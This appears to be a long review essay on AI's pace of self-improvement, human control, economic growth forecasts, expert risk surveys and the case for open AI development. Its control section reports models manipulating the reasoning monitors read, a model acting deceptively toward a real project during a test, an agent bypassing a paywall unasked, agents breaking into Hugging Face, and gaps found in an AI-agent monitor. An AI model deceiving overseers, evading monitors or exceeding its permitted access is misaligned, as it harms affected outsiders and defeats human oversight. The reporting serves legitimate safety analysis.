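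Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks the engineering gains are much more certain than the scientific ones. In Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026), he argued that AI could already automate a major part of AI research because nearly everyone he met at the leading companies now used it to code. But he told a reader that the evidence for paradigm-shifting insights from AI was thin. AI has since proved some famous theorems, so a general lack of originality no longer seems to explain this. Choosing a problem worth a month's work, when no proof checker can confirm that the work is finished, may be a separate skill from proving theorems.

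As long as people have to supply a fixed amount of this judgement for each discovery, they will limit the pace of any runaway loop, however good the software gets. If AI learned to supply the judgement too, that limit would disappear, possibly suddenly. An AI that can do 90 percent of research is therefore weaker evidence of an approaching runaway loop than it sounds, but AI might not take long to learn the remaining 10 percent.

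### Whether people are still in control

So far, the strongest reason to think people remain in control of AI is that it isn't yet capable enough to take control from them. In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, but it based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk.

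This kind of safety argument relies on the models' weakness, so it will eventually stop holding as they improve, and nobody knows when. If models are improving twice as fast as before, that will happen sooner. Better safeguards could replace this argument, but METR saw evidence that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would think, and Anthropic withheld that evidence from the public version.

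Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has similar worries about monitoring, which usually includes reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. According to The AI Downside's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Calls Its AI ‘An Alien Mind’* (2026), he said that reading this reasoning was becoming less reliable, partly because models were getting better at manipulating it. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki wrote that people alive today will see machines meaningfully smarter than themselves. He also thought that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

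He called for international coordination, and according to Mowshowitz's summary of the essay, OpenAI would also hold back further scaling on its own if necessary. Customers and investors may not want to hear a chief scientist admit that his company can't keep going at full speed, and he can see internal results that outsiders can't. But he is predicting a problem, and has not reported that his models have escaped control. He also expects AI to improve itself within a few years, which the experiments above neither confirm nor rule out.

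Some evidence comes from what models have done. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 behaved deceptively and harmfully towards a real software project outside the test, though the institute found no evidence of lasting damage. Bot Mutiny also reports that during a statistics project at Anthropic, Claude got around a paywall to download vote totals from Georgia, although nobody had asked it to. It didn't reach individual voters' records. The incident was minor, but it is a fairly clear case of an AI pursuing an ordinary task by means its user hadn't approved.

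Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably answer that people found these failures and can fix them, as they would with any unreliable product. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after its agents broke into Hugging Face, so people could evidently still stop it. The incidents also support Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to give each AI only the access it needs, since an agent that can't reach the open internet can't do much harm to outsiders.

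But people can fix only the failures they notice. METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitored its internal agents and found several vulnerabilities in the system as it stood in July. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its live systems, though METR hasn't verified this. Security testing should work this way, which is mildly encouraging, but OpenAI was relying on a monitor with gaps while its agents were doing a growing share of its research. If those agents help to build the next model or its monitor, an uncaught mistake could affect later models too.

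### What each side predicts

People who think AI has begun to speed up its own development expect the effect to grow soon. Cotra says that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz quotes a less extreme forecast by Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours. Todd extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data and projected that Claude would lead research there by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Both forecasts extrapolate from a short period of unusually fast progress, so a new bottleneck could make either one wrong.

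On the normal view, engineering should keep getting cheaper while people do more of the choosing and checking. Progress might settle at its new, faster pace instead of accelerating again. Even if it did accelerate, Narayanan and Kapoor would expect companies and governments to take years to put the results to use. An AI that could do open-ended research without people would be the strongest evidence against their view.

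The next year of progress will therefore be informative if someone separates the effect of AI from the effect of more chips. Suppose that by October 2027 AI does far more of Anthropic's research and the company's computing power has grown at its usual rate. If progress is still only twice as fast as the old baseline, diminishing returns are cancelling out most of the extra research. If it is four times as fast, a loop with r above 1 will look much more likely, though a lucky human discovery could produce the same result. A company could learn more by giving similar research teams different amounts of computing power and AI help and comparing what they discover.

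Benchmarks will be less useful for this because the best models already get most of the answers right. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, say that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is how long a task can be, in human working time, for a model to complete it with a given reliability. But METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks used are cleaner than most real work, and that the human times are closer to those of a new hire than of someone who knows the job well.

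Repeating the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues on a larger scale would test the disagreement better. If it used thirty unpublished papers instead of two, and reviewers didn't know which submissions came from humans, a run of acceptances would be hard for people who see AI as a normal technology to explain away. Epoch AI has divided AI research into more than sixty tasks and rated how far AI can automate each one, from 0 to 5. The lowest scores matter most. If the average rises from 3 to 4 but choosing research questions stays at 1, the pace of research still depends on people.

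Control is harder to measure, because a fall in reported incidents could mean either that models behave better or that they hide their behaviour better. One way to tell which is for one team to train a model to misbehave in secret and another to try to catch it with the company's normal tools. If monitors kept catching such models as capabilities rose, that would support the normal side's claim that deception is an engineering problem. If they caught fewer with each generation, a company could no longer treat a month with few reported incidents as evidence that its AI was safe.

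## Evidence on how fast AI changes the economy and what forecasters expect

AI can improve quickly in the laboratory without changing society quickly. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI* (2026) quotes the Stanford economist Charles Jones, who notes that a desktop computer is roughly 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s, but its owner isn't 100 million times more productive. ITIF's *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine* (2025) reports that American output per hour grew by 2.3 percent a year from 1947 to 2007 and by only 1.6 percent a year after that. Anyone who expects AI to transform the economy within a few years has to explain why it will do so when such a large increase in computing power did not.

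### Adding up the tasks

The best-known low estimate comes from Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who won the Nobel prize in 2024. In a paper that year, he relied on the standard result that when a technology makes some tasks cheaper, productivity across the economy rises by roughly those tasks' share of the economy multiplied by the average cost saving.

Acemoglu took about 20 percent of the economy's tasks to be exposed to AI, and assumed that firms would find it profitable to automate 23 percent of those within ten years. That is 4.6 percent of the economy. Early experiments with AI assistants suggested that they cut labour costs by about 27 percent. Labour is only part of the cost of a task, so the overall saving was about 15.4 percent:

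0.046 × 0.154 ≈ 0.0071

AI would raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital, by no more than 0.71 percent over ten years, according to Acemoglu's abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). Acemoglu thought even this was too high because the experiments behind the estimate covered easy tasks. Much of the economy consists of hard tasks, in his view, where success depends on context and an AI has no clear measure of success to learn from.

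The formula is valid within its limits, but the result depends heavily on the inputs. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) notes that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of those inputs and got about 0.7 percentage points a year instead of 0.7 percent over a decade.

By late 2026 the inputs to Acemoglu's estimate look outdated. The cost savings came from chatbots that helped people write and code, but agents now do much of the coding themselves. AI has also become very good at some hard tasks, such as proving theorems, though it is still poor at open-ended research. Acemoglu's point about tasks with no clear measure of success therefore holds up much better than his point about hard tasks in general.

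Updating the inputs isn't enough to produce a transformation, though. If firms automated half of the exposed tasks, equal to 10 percent of the economy, and halved the cost of those tasks, the gain would be 5 percent over ten years. That is about seven times Acemoglu's figure, but only about half a percentage point a year.

Acemoglu has hardly changed his forecast. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, reports that in June 2026 Acemoglu still expected a gain of about 0.55 percent over the next decade. He also said that huge gains would require something close to AGI, which he doubts is near. His calculation leaves out AI that replaces workers altogether or invents new products, so it can't be used to predict the effects of such AI.

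### When output buys more workers

Tom Davidson modelled that case in 2021, and Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the arguments in 2023. They all start from the fact that a richer economy can build more machines but can't quickly produce more people. If AI can do people's work, a richer economy can build more workers too.

Suppose an AI worker costs $60,000 to build, including its chips and power supply, and produces $60,000 worth of goods a year. If the economy spends 30 percent of its output on building more AI workers, it adds 30 percent to the workforce each year. A tenth of the existing workers wear out each year, so the workforce and its output both grow by 20 percent a year.

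That growth is fast but steady. It accelerates if some of the AI workers do research that makes AI workers cheaper. When the price of an AI worker falls to $30,000, growth rises to 50 percent a year, and at $15,000 it reaches 110 percent. This feedback loop is like the one in AI research, except that it involves factories and power stations as well as software.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, conclude that AI able to substitute broadly for human labour could plausibly make economic growth about ten times as fast, much as the Industrial Revolution did. If annual growth rose from 3 percent to 30 percent, the world economy would double in less than three years instead of about 23. They consider nine counterarguments, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and find that none decisively rules out such growth. They also think we shouldn't be highly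 confident that it will happen, because governments might restrict AI and land, energy and capital are hard to accumulate quickly.

In the example above, the AI workers do every job. If one in ten jobs still needed a person, the supply of people would limit the output of the rest.

### The slowest task

Jones and his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti have built a model around this problem. They call the tasks that hold everything else back "weak links". Jones likes the example of the space shuttle Challenger. A single failed seal destroyed it in 1986, however good the rest of the machine was.

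In their model, a number written σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is below 1, every task is essential, and even an infinite amount of one leaves total output finite. Suppose AI can do some tasks without limit, and those tasks account for a share s of the economy. If nothing else changes, GDP is multiplied by:

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

The table gives the results for three values of σ. Jones and Tonetti mostly use 0.3.

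| What AI does without limit | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of the economy) | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| All cognitive work (one third) | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| Nearly everything (95%) | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

So if Jones and Tonetti are right about σ, an AI that could do every office job in the country instantly and for free would make the country less than a fifth richer. This helps explain why great progress in programming has had so little effect on GDP.

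The result is very sensitive to σ, especially in the bottom row, and nobody knows what σ would be in an economy that AI had already radically changed. The formula also assumes that people whose work is automated stop working. In practice, many of them could move to the remaining tasks, which would make the gain larger.

Jones and Tonetti also simulated an economy in which automation helps people and machines find new ideas, and those ideas lead to more automation. In one version, machines improve at the rate they have across American business since 1950. Growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and people are 13 percent richer in 2060 than they would have been on the old trend. In the other version, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2 percent, passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Incomes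 become infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

Infinite income is impossible, but the result shows that the weak-link model and the explosive-growth models predict the same outcome once no task needs a person, though they differ on how long that takes. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) replies to Jones with a forecast of at least 30 percent growth by 2040, because it expects automation to come earlier than he is willing to imagine. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks economists and AI optimists differ largely because economists take bottlenecks so seriously.

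Jones and Tonetti's figures for past automation are also shaky. They asked ChatGPT which tasks people had automated by which year. They estimate that machines in private business have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers. If ChatGPT overstated the rate of automation by a factor of two, that minimum falls to 0.1 percentage points.

In the slow version, they tried three assumptions about the very long run: machines eventually do everything, the share of tasks needing people shrinks towards zero, or 3 percent of tasks always need people. Growth eventually explodes under the first assumption and falls to about 0.5 percent a year under the third, but the three paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years. This may be their most useful result for thinking about the long-term future, though they mention it only briefly. If the model is roughly right, decades of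 ordinary growth would be almost no evidence about whether AI will eventually transform the economy.

Some weak links also depend on what people choose to allow. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that may need people for decades include rewiring an old building and caring for a confused dementia patient overnight. Better robots might do the rewiring, but whether they care for the patient depends partly on what families and regulators will accept. Legislatures can also remove weak links that the law creates, such as a requirement that a doctor sign every prescription.

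Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that the risks of AI may arrive early even if growth is slow. Weak links delay the benefits, but breaking just one link can be enough to do great damage.

### Spending on AI and gains from AI

Companies are spending heavily on AI. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, puts American investment in data centres and the equipment inside them at about 2.5 percent of GDP, or roughly $840 billion a year. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* (2026) describes a projection that the buildout will cost $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032. That averages 3.63 percent of American GDP a year, a larger share than the railways took.

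Spending of this kind raises GDP whether or not AI turns out to be useful, because the construction itself counts toward GDP. Jason Furman, who was President Obama's chief economist, used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate how much. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres was 1.3 percent of GDP above its earlier trend. About 1 percentage point of that went on imported equipment, which doesn't add to American GDP, so the buildout had raised GDP by about 0.3 percent. Share prices had also risen, which makes shareholders spend more, and including that effect brought the total to about 0.6 percent.

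Furman warns in *What If* that the Federal Reserve's model tends to show small responses, partly because it is based on data from calmer times. But a larger figure wouldn't be evidence that AI is transforming the economy, because his simulation leaves out any gain in productivity. He also calculates that if the boom ended and the share-price gains disappeared, growth would fall by about half a percentage point in the following year.

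The scale of investment shows what investors expect. Wachter and Wachter report in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* that the five largest American technology firms spent $380 billion on capital projects in 2025, and that forecasters expected roughly double that in 2026. They calculate that this much investment is consistent with expecting a boom that would raise productivity in the AI sector about 2.7-fold. But investors can be badly wrong, and they can also lose money on a technology that changes the world, as many did with railways.

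Economists disagree about whether AI has raised productivity so far. In *AI真的提高了生产力了吗* (Feng, 2026), Furman calculates that American output per hour has grown by an average of 2.1 percent a year since the end of 2019. He thinks AI may have contributed about half a percentage point in total over that period. In the same article, Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, says AI explains none of the recent growth and that total factor productivity fell in 2026.

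Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports an argument that productivity growth doubled in 2025 as companies began to benefit from AI. Imas (2026), in *What is the impact of AI on productivity*, at first found no effect in the national statistics but changed his mind in March 2026 after a large upward revision. Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the Federal Reserve (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, think productivity did pick up, but mostly for reasons that predate generative AI.

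Such disagreement is normal when the effect is small. In his November article, Furman says you can see signs of higher productivity "if you squint", but calls them "debatable and not large".

Adoption has moved faster than productivity. Carollo and colleagues find that use of AI is growing rapidly among consumers and firms, although most firms don't use it intensively and many don't use it at all. They see some effect on people early in their careers and on a few narrow occupations, but only small and mixed effects on jobs overall. But they think that AI will probably have large and lasting effects on productivity, and that most of the change is still to come.

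The usual explanation for the gap is a J-curve, in which a new technology lowers firms' productivity before raising it. Furman told reporters that some firms have hired many people to work out how to use AI but have not yet benefited, that most have barely started, and that perhaps 10 percent have worked it out and gained a great deal. The J-curve explanation is plausible, and there was a similar delay when factories adopted electricity. But we should expect weak productivity figures today whether AI is about to raise productivity or never will, so the figures don't help us tell which is true.

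Furman forecasts that productivity growth will rise from 1.5 percent a year to about 2.5 percent, rather than to the 10 percent that some people in Silicon Valley hope for. Compared with 1.5 percent growth, ten years of 2.5 percent growth would leave output per hour about 10 percent higher, and ten years of 10 percent growth would leave it more than twice as high. The increase Furman expects would be one of the best economic developments in decades and still well within the range of a normal technology.

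### How important forecasters expect AI to be

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI scientists, economists, people from industry and policy, and "superforecasters", who have done very well in past forecasting competitions. It asked them where AI will rank in 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is for events like the rise of humans.

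The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in April and May 2026, experts gave an average probability of 35 percent to level 8, 24 percent to level 9 and 11 percent to level 10. Superforecasters gave 34, 23 and 8.5 percent. The typical expert therefore expects AI to be about as important as electricity, which is the normal view, but experts on average give about a one-in-three chance that it will be at least as important as farming.

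Both groups now expect AI to have a larger impact. In the panel's first round, in summer 2025, experts gave a 63 percent chance that AI would be at least a technology of the century (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). By spring 2026 the figures add up to 70 percent. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rating rose only from 7.86 to 8.06, while the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89.

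This is the best available evidence on how informed people compare AI with past technologies, but the scale measures the size of an effect, not whether anyone could have changed it. Farming gets a 9, yet Garfinkel's examples suggest it would probably have spread no matter what any one group of farmers did. An expert could be certain that AI belongs at level 9 and still think today's choices about it will make no difference in a thousand years.

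### How fast forecasters expect the economy to grow

The institute and several universities also surveyed 69 leading economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports that the median forecast in each group was for the American economy to grow about 2.5 percent a year. Government and private forecasters typically expect 2 percent in the medium run and 1.7 percent in the long run.

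The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) includes forecasts for a scenario of very rapid progress. In this scenario, AI in 2030 outperforms every software engineer and runs companies as well as a highly competent chief executive, and robots do nearly all industrial work faster than people can. Economists gave this a 14 percent chance of being the closest match to reality. Even if it happened, the median economist expected growth of only 3.5 percent a year in 2050, and the economists thought there was an 80 percent chance that the figure would be between 1 and 7 percent.

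These forecasts are low even compared with the weak-link model, whose fast version approaches 10 percent growth by 2040. The economists cited slow adoption, shortages of energy and chips, ageing populations and the lack of any precedent for double-digit growth in a rich country. Some also cited war, social collapse and extinction, which would also keep growth low, so a forecast of 3.5 percent doesn't necessarily mean that an economist expects AI to have mild effects.

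The economists did expect large changes in how many people work and how wealth is distributed. In the rapid scenario, the median economist thought that the share of adults working or looking for work would fall from 62.6 percent to 55 percent by 2050, and that the richest tenth of Americans would hold 80 percent of the wealth. The country last had that much inequality in 1939. These figures may matter more than growth to people who fear concentrated power.

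*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* also finds that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, so an impressive new model is unlikely to settle the argument. Better evidence would come from seeing whether output rises sharply in an industry where AI can already do nearly all the tasks.

### Estimates of extinction risk

The largest survey of AI researchers on the chance that AI leads to human extinction or a similarly bad outcome is from autumn 2023, before AI agents could do much. AI Impacts, a research group, asked 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. It used four versions of the question, and according to its *FAQ*, the median answer was 5 percent for three of them and 10 percent for the other.

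In the exception, one version of the question asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Another asked how likely this was to happen because humans couldn't control AI. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. But people who got the first version gave a median of 5 percent, and those who got the second gave 10 percent. Naming a cause apparently made the disaster easier to imagine. We should therefore treat all of these numbers as uncertain by at least about a factor of two.

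The survey is good evidence that worry about extinction extends beyond a few eccentrics and people who sell AI. Its estimates are a poor guide to the actual probability, because being good at training neural networks doesn't make someone good at predicting what will happen to civilisation, and nobody has a track record of predicting extinction.

More recent estimates come from individuals. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger estimated a more than 10 percent chance of extinction within a decade. In November, Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback, said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia.

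These statements are hard to compare with each other or with the survey. Hubinger was talking about extinction, which a takeover might not cause. "High" might mean 20 percent to one listener and 60 percent to another. Most of the survey's questions had no deadline, so someone could agree with its median answer and still expect nothing to go wrong for 200 years.

Both men also chose careers in AI safety, which people who think AI is harmless seldom do. They know far more about the subject than most people, so it would be a mistake to ignore them. But we would expect some people in their field to give alarming numbers even if the risk were small, and a researcher who puts the risk at 0.1 percent rarely makes the news.

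### Reading a forecast correctly

The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its 2025 report that experts gave a 23 percent chance to a rapid scenario by 2030. A discussion of *Introducing LEAP* (2025) had pointed out that the institute never asked for that probability. It asked the experts to guess what share of the panel would eventually say that the rapid scenario was the best match. An expert who was certain that 23 percent of the panel would choose it, and that most of the others would choose something slower, would have answered 23 percent while giving the scenario almost no chance.

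The panel's forecast about AGI needs the same care, because it partly depends on how reluctant panellists will be to agree that AGI exists. In spring 2026, the median expert saw an 80 percent chance that most panellists would agree before 2100. The definition required an AI to beat 90 percent of professionals at nearly all the non-physical work in every occupation, at no more than five times the cost. If most panellists did agree, the median date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance of agreement by 2039.

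### The forecasters' record

Economists have underestimated technology before. Smith (2026), in *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*, recalls Paul Krugman's 1998 prediction that by 2005 or so it would be clear that the internet had affected the economy no more than the fax machine. America was already in a productivity boom driven by information technology at the time, but the boom was temporary, so extrapolating from it would also have been wrong.

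Groups of forecasters usually do better than that. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about one million resolved forecasting questions. Overall, events happened about as often as the crowd had predicted, although the forecasts were systematically biased in some of the most consequential areas. The questions looked ahead from hours to years, so this evidence tells us little about forecasts for 2050.

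Forecasters have recently underestimated how quickly AI's capabilities would improve. In April 2026 the institute's panel predicted the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a person, that AI would be able to complete with 80 percent reliability by the end of the year. The record at the time was 1.5 hours, and the experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours.

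In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert saw a 60 percent chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven, in September 2026. If the 60 percent were spread evenly over the fifteen years, the chance of a solution in the first year would be 4 percent.

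The early results are what we would expect if AI were advancing faster than the panel thought, but they are a biased sample. A question about whether something will happen by 2040 can be resolved early only if it happens. Forecasts that were too optimistic won't be shown wrong until the deadline passes, so for now the known results will make the panel seem to underestimate progress more than it does.

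The economic forecasts haven't had a comparable test, and their first important deadline is 2030. If AI can run a company as well as a good chief executive by then, but the American economy is still growing by about 3 percent a year, the economists will have been right that bottlenecks limit AI's effect on growth, even if they misjudged how capable AI would become.

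## Whether a species-level technology should be openly developed

People who agree that AI may decide humanity's long-term future can still disagree about who should have it. Announcing his Open Frontier meeting in 2025, Konwinski said "We must open the frontier for all of humanity", according to Karutis in *Inside Laude Lounge @ NeurIPS 2025*. Bostrom warns in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* that openness could leave a careful developer unable to slow down when it most needs to. Forethought, the research organisation where MacAskill works, has drafted a treaty under which a few governments would build AGI together and ban rival projects on their territory. Konwinski most fears a few companies controlling AI, Bostrom a reckless race, and Forethought one country ending up with all the power. All three fears are reasonable if the stakes are as high as Konwinski, Bostrom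 and Forethought think.

### What people mean by "open"

Companies often call a model open when they have published only its weights, as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, point out. At least five arrangements are easy to confuse:

- Open weights: anyone can download and change the model, but they can't rebuild it from scratch.
- Open source: the developer also publishes the code, and enough about the training data for others to build something similar.
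- Open science: researchers publish their methods and findings, with or without a model.
- Shared benefits: people get cheap use of AI, or a share of the money it makes, even if nobody outside the company ever sees the weights.
- Joint control: many states or the public decide what happens to AI.

Whether AI should belong to humanity is a separate question from whether model weights should be published. A company could train a model in secret, publish its weights, and still not be accountable to anyone, and an international body could keep its model's weights private while paying every country a dividend.

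Bostrom adds that developers can be open about their safety techniques, their goals, or how capable their systems are. He thinks openness about safety techniques is almost always good, provided it doesn't reveal too much else. For example, a company could publish a better way to detect a deceptive model without releasing the model itself.

### Konwinski and Choi

In his essay on concentrated power, Konwinski accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or build biological weapons, and understands why someone would want to limit access to it. But he thinks people have hardly examined the assumption that AI is safer when fewer people control it. Nobody planned for control of AI to become so concentrated. A new frontier model costs billions of dollars to train, chips are scarce, and the best researchers tend to go where the chips are. Universities that made many of the early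 breakthroughs now have almost no access to the most advanced systems.

He summarises his view as "Safety is not secrecy. Safety is error correction." He argues that medicine, aviation and engineering improved because talented people could openly challenge assumptions and find mistakes.

Aviation supports him only partly. Investigators publish what went wrong after a crash, and every airline can learn from it. But manufacturers don't publish complete blueprints, and nobody may fly passengers without a licence. Flying became safer partly because independent people could examine the evidence, which they could do without having their own airliners. People can also correct an error only if some of them survive it, so if AI is a species-level technology, outsiders need to find the worst mistakes before release. This is a strong argument for letting many more researchers study frontier models,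 but a weaker one for letting anyone download them.

Konwinski, who says he doesn't support openness at all costs, wants a research commons in which universities, companies, governments and donors pool enough money, chips and staff to work at the frontier. He admits that it wouldn't match the budgets of the largest companies, but hopes that smaller budgets would lead its researchers to ideas the companies overlook. Its researchers could also find flaws in other people's models, and it could train experts who don't depend on an AI company for their careers. It probably couldn't stop a much richer company from pulling ahead, so it would do more to make concentrated power visible than to prevent it.

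In *A Call for Expanding the AI Frontier for All*, Stanford computer scientist Yejin Choi (2025) told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that AI research had converged on making models bigger, which only a handful of companies can afford. She argued that when most of the world can't experiment at the frontier, we lose the scientific discoveries those people would have made. Karutis quotes her saying that AI should be "of, by, and for humans – all humans".

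That slogan combines several goals. AI might be "for" all humans if it were cheap and useful everywhere. Choi points out that leading models do worse in many languages other than English, and that companies can't fix this just by patching the gaps afterwards. For AI to be "by" all humans, many more people have to be able to build it, so she asks governments to fund public datasets, shared computing power, and fellowships that connect researchers across borders. She also wants models that learn from much less data. Morrison, in *Catalyzing Discovery*, describes her work on transferring knowledge from very large models to small ones that need far less computing power.

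If that research succeeds, a university in a poor country could build a capable model without anyone's permission, as supporters of open development hope, but so could a terrorist group, as opponents fear. Governments would also find it harder to restrict AI by monitoring a few large data centres. Choi's programme could therefore spread AI widely even if every frontier company kept its weights secret.

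Some people who worry about catastrophe still favour openness. Yoshua Bengio, who signed the 2023 statement on extinction, spoke up for open science at the same gathering as Choi. He thought open communities had their own strengths, such as shared data, and that failure could leave us "either at the hands of bad people or at the hands of bad AI".

### The internet and the Manhattan Project

Konwinski's favourite precedent is the internet. The large telecoms and computing companies had strong incentives to build a closed system, but researchers published protocols that anyone could use. Cloud computing, much of the software industry and the mass of public text used to train today's models all grew on top of those protocols.

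The obvious precedent for closed development is the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the atomic bomb. Before it began, the physicist Leo Szilard had tried to persuade colleagues not to publish work on nuclear chain reactions. But secrecy did not keep the bomb in American hands for long. Bostrom notes in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that the Soviet Union tested its own bomb four years after the war with help from spies inside the project, and would have needed only another year or two without them. Many of the project's scientists had joined because they feared that Germany would get the bomb first, but they kept working after Germany's defeat. When they later argued for international control, few people in power listened.

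The Manhattan Project is a poor argument for secrecy, but that doesn't mean the physicists should have published everything. An internet protocol lets computers exchange messages, and although criminals use it too, no single user can destroy a city with it. The principle of the bomb was more dangerous, but anyone who knew it still needed several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Publishing a model's weights is more like handing over the finished material, because the developer has already done the expensive training. How much this matters depends on what one person can do with the model. The risk from publishing the weights of a system that translates poetry, for example, is much closer to that of publishing a protocol than to that of handing over plutonium.

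### Losing the option to slow down

Bostrom wrote his paper on openness in 2017, when most leading laboratories still published a great deal. He thought openness was probably good in the short run, because people can copy software at almost no cost and more of them would benefit from it. He worried mainly about the last stages before superintelligence.

Developers who share their algorithms differ mainly in their chips and data, so more of them end up close to the leader. Suppose a company needs six months to test its safety controls once the rest of its AI works. With a nine-month lead, it can run the tests and still finish three months ahead. If openness has cut its lead to two months, it will finish four months behind a rival that skips them. Controls that make an AI slower create the same problem. Bostrom imagines a safe AI that runs at a hundredth of the speed of an unsafe one, which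 only a developer with a large lead could use without being overtaken.

This argument assumes that the leading company would use its lead to work on safety. If it would instead use the nine months to become more powerful, the world loses nothing when open development removes that lead, and may be better off. Whether to protect a company's lead therefore depends heavily on which company has it and whether anyone can hold that company to its promises.

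Bostrom agrees that openness makes it less likely that one developer monopolises AI, but he doubts that it spreads power evenly. Once everyone has the same algorithms, chips matter more, and rich companies and governments own most of them. If the last step is instead one clever idea, openness gives a small group a better chance of finding it, because the group can build on everyone else's work. A frontier model now costs billions to train, so an open algorithm gives an ordinary person much less power than it gives a company with a data centre.

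He is also sceptical that many AIs would keep each other in check. Modern humans competed with one another, but that did little to help the other human species alive at the time. Open code could make matters worse, since developers who build on the same code may all copy the same flaw.

His best argument for openness resembles Konwinski's. A developer gets clear feedback about whether its AI is capable, but can easily fool itself about whether the AI is safe, so outside criticism should help safety more than it helps capabilities. METR's recent work suggests that this is right, but also that outside criticism doesn't always require publication. Its researchers were able to find gaps in OpenAI's monitoring because OpenAI gave them access.

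Developers could compromise by being open now and closed later, when the danger is greater, but Bostrom notes that this would defeat much of the purpose of openness. People who fear a monopoly want developers to commit to sharing AI even when it becomes extremely valuable, and a developer that can stop whenever it likes hasn't made that commitment. For example, openness was part of OpenAI's brand in 2017, but the company later kept its most capable models closed.

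### When one optimist is enough

*The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a problem that arises even if everyone means well. Several people can each take some action alone, such as publishing a discovery, and each does so if they think it would do more good than harm. Somebody will probably be too optimistic and act. The more people there are, the more likely this becomes.

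If each person has a chance p of mistaking a harmful action for a good one, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of N people goes ahead is:

1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose publishing a model would do 1 unit of net harm, and each company's estimate of that harm is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1 unit. One company then has about a 16 percent chance of wrongly deciding to publish. With four companies, the chance that at least one does so is about 50 percent, and with ten it is 82 percent.

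Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. The companies could share their reasoning or take a vote. If they can't talk, each could demand better evidence than it would if deciding alone. In a simple version of their model, a single company should publish whenever its estimate is positive, but each of four should wait until its estimate is at least 1. American microbiologists took a similar collective approach in 1974, when they paused research on combining DNA from different organisms until they agreed on safety guidelines at a conference the following year.

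One objection is that many good things happened because one person refused to go along with everyone else. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues reply that a vote might include people who couldn't act themselves, such as the public, and who might have supported him. They also suggest that we are more likely to remember unilateral acts that turned out well.

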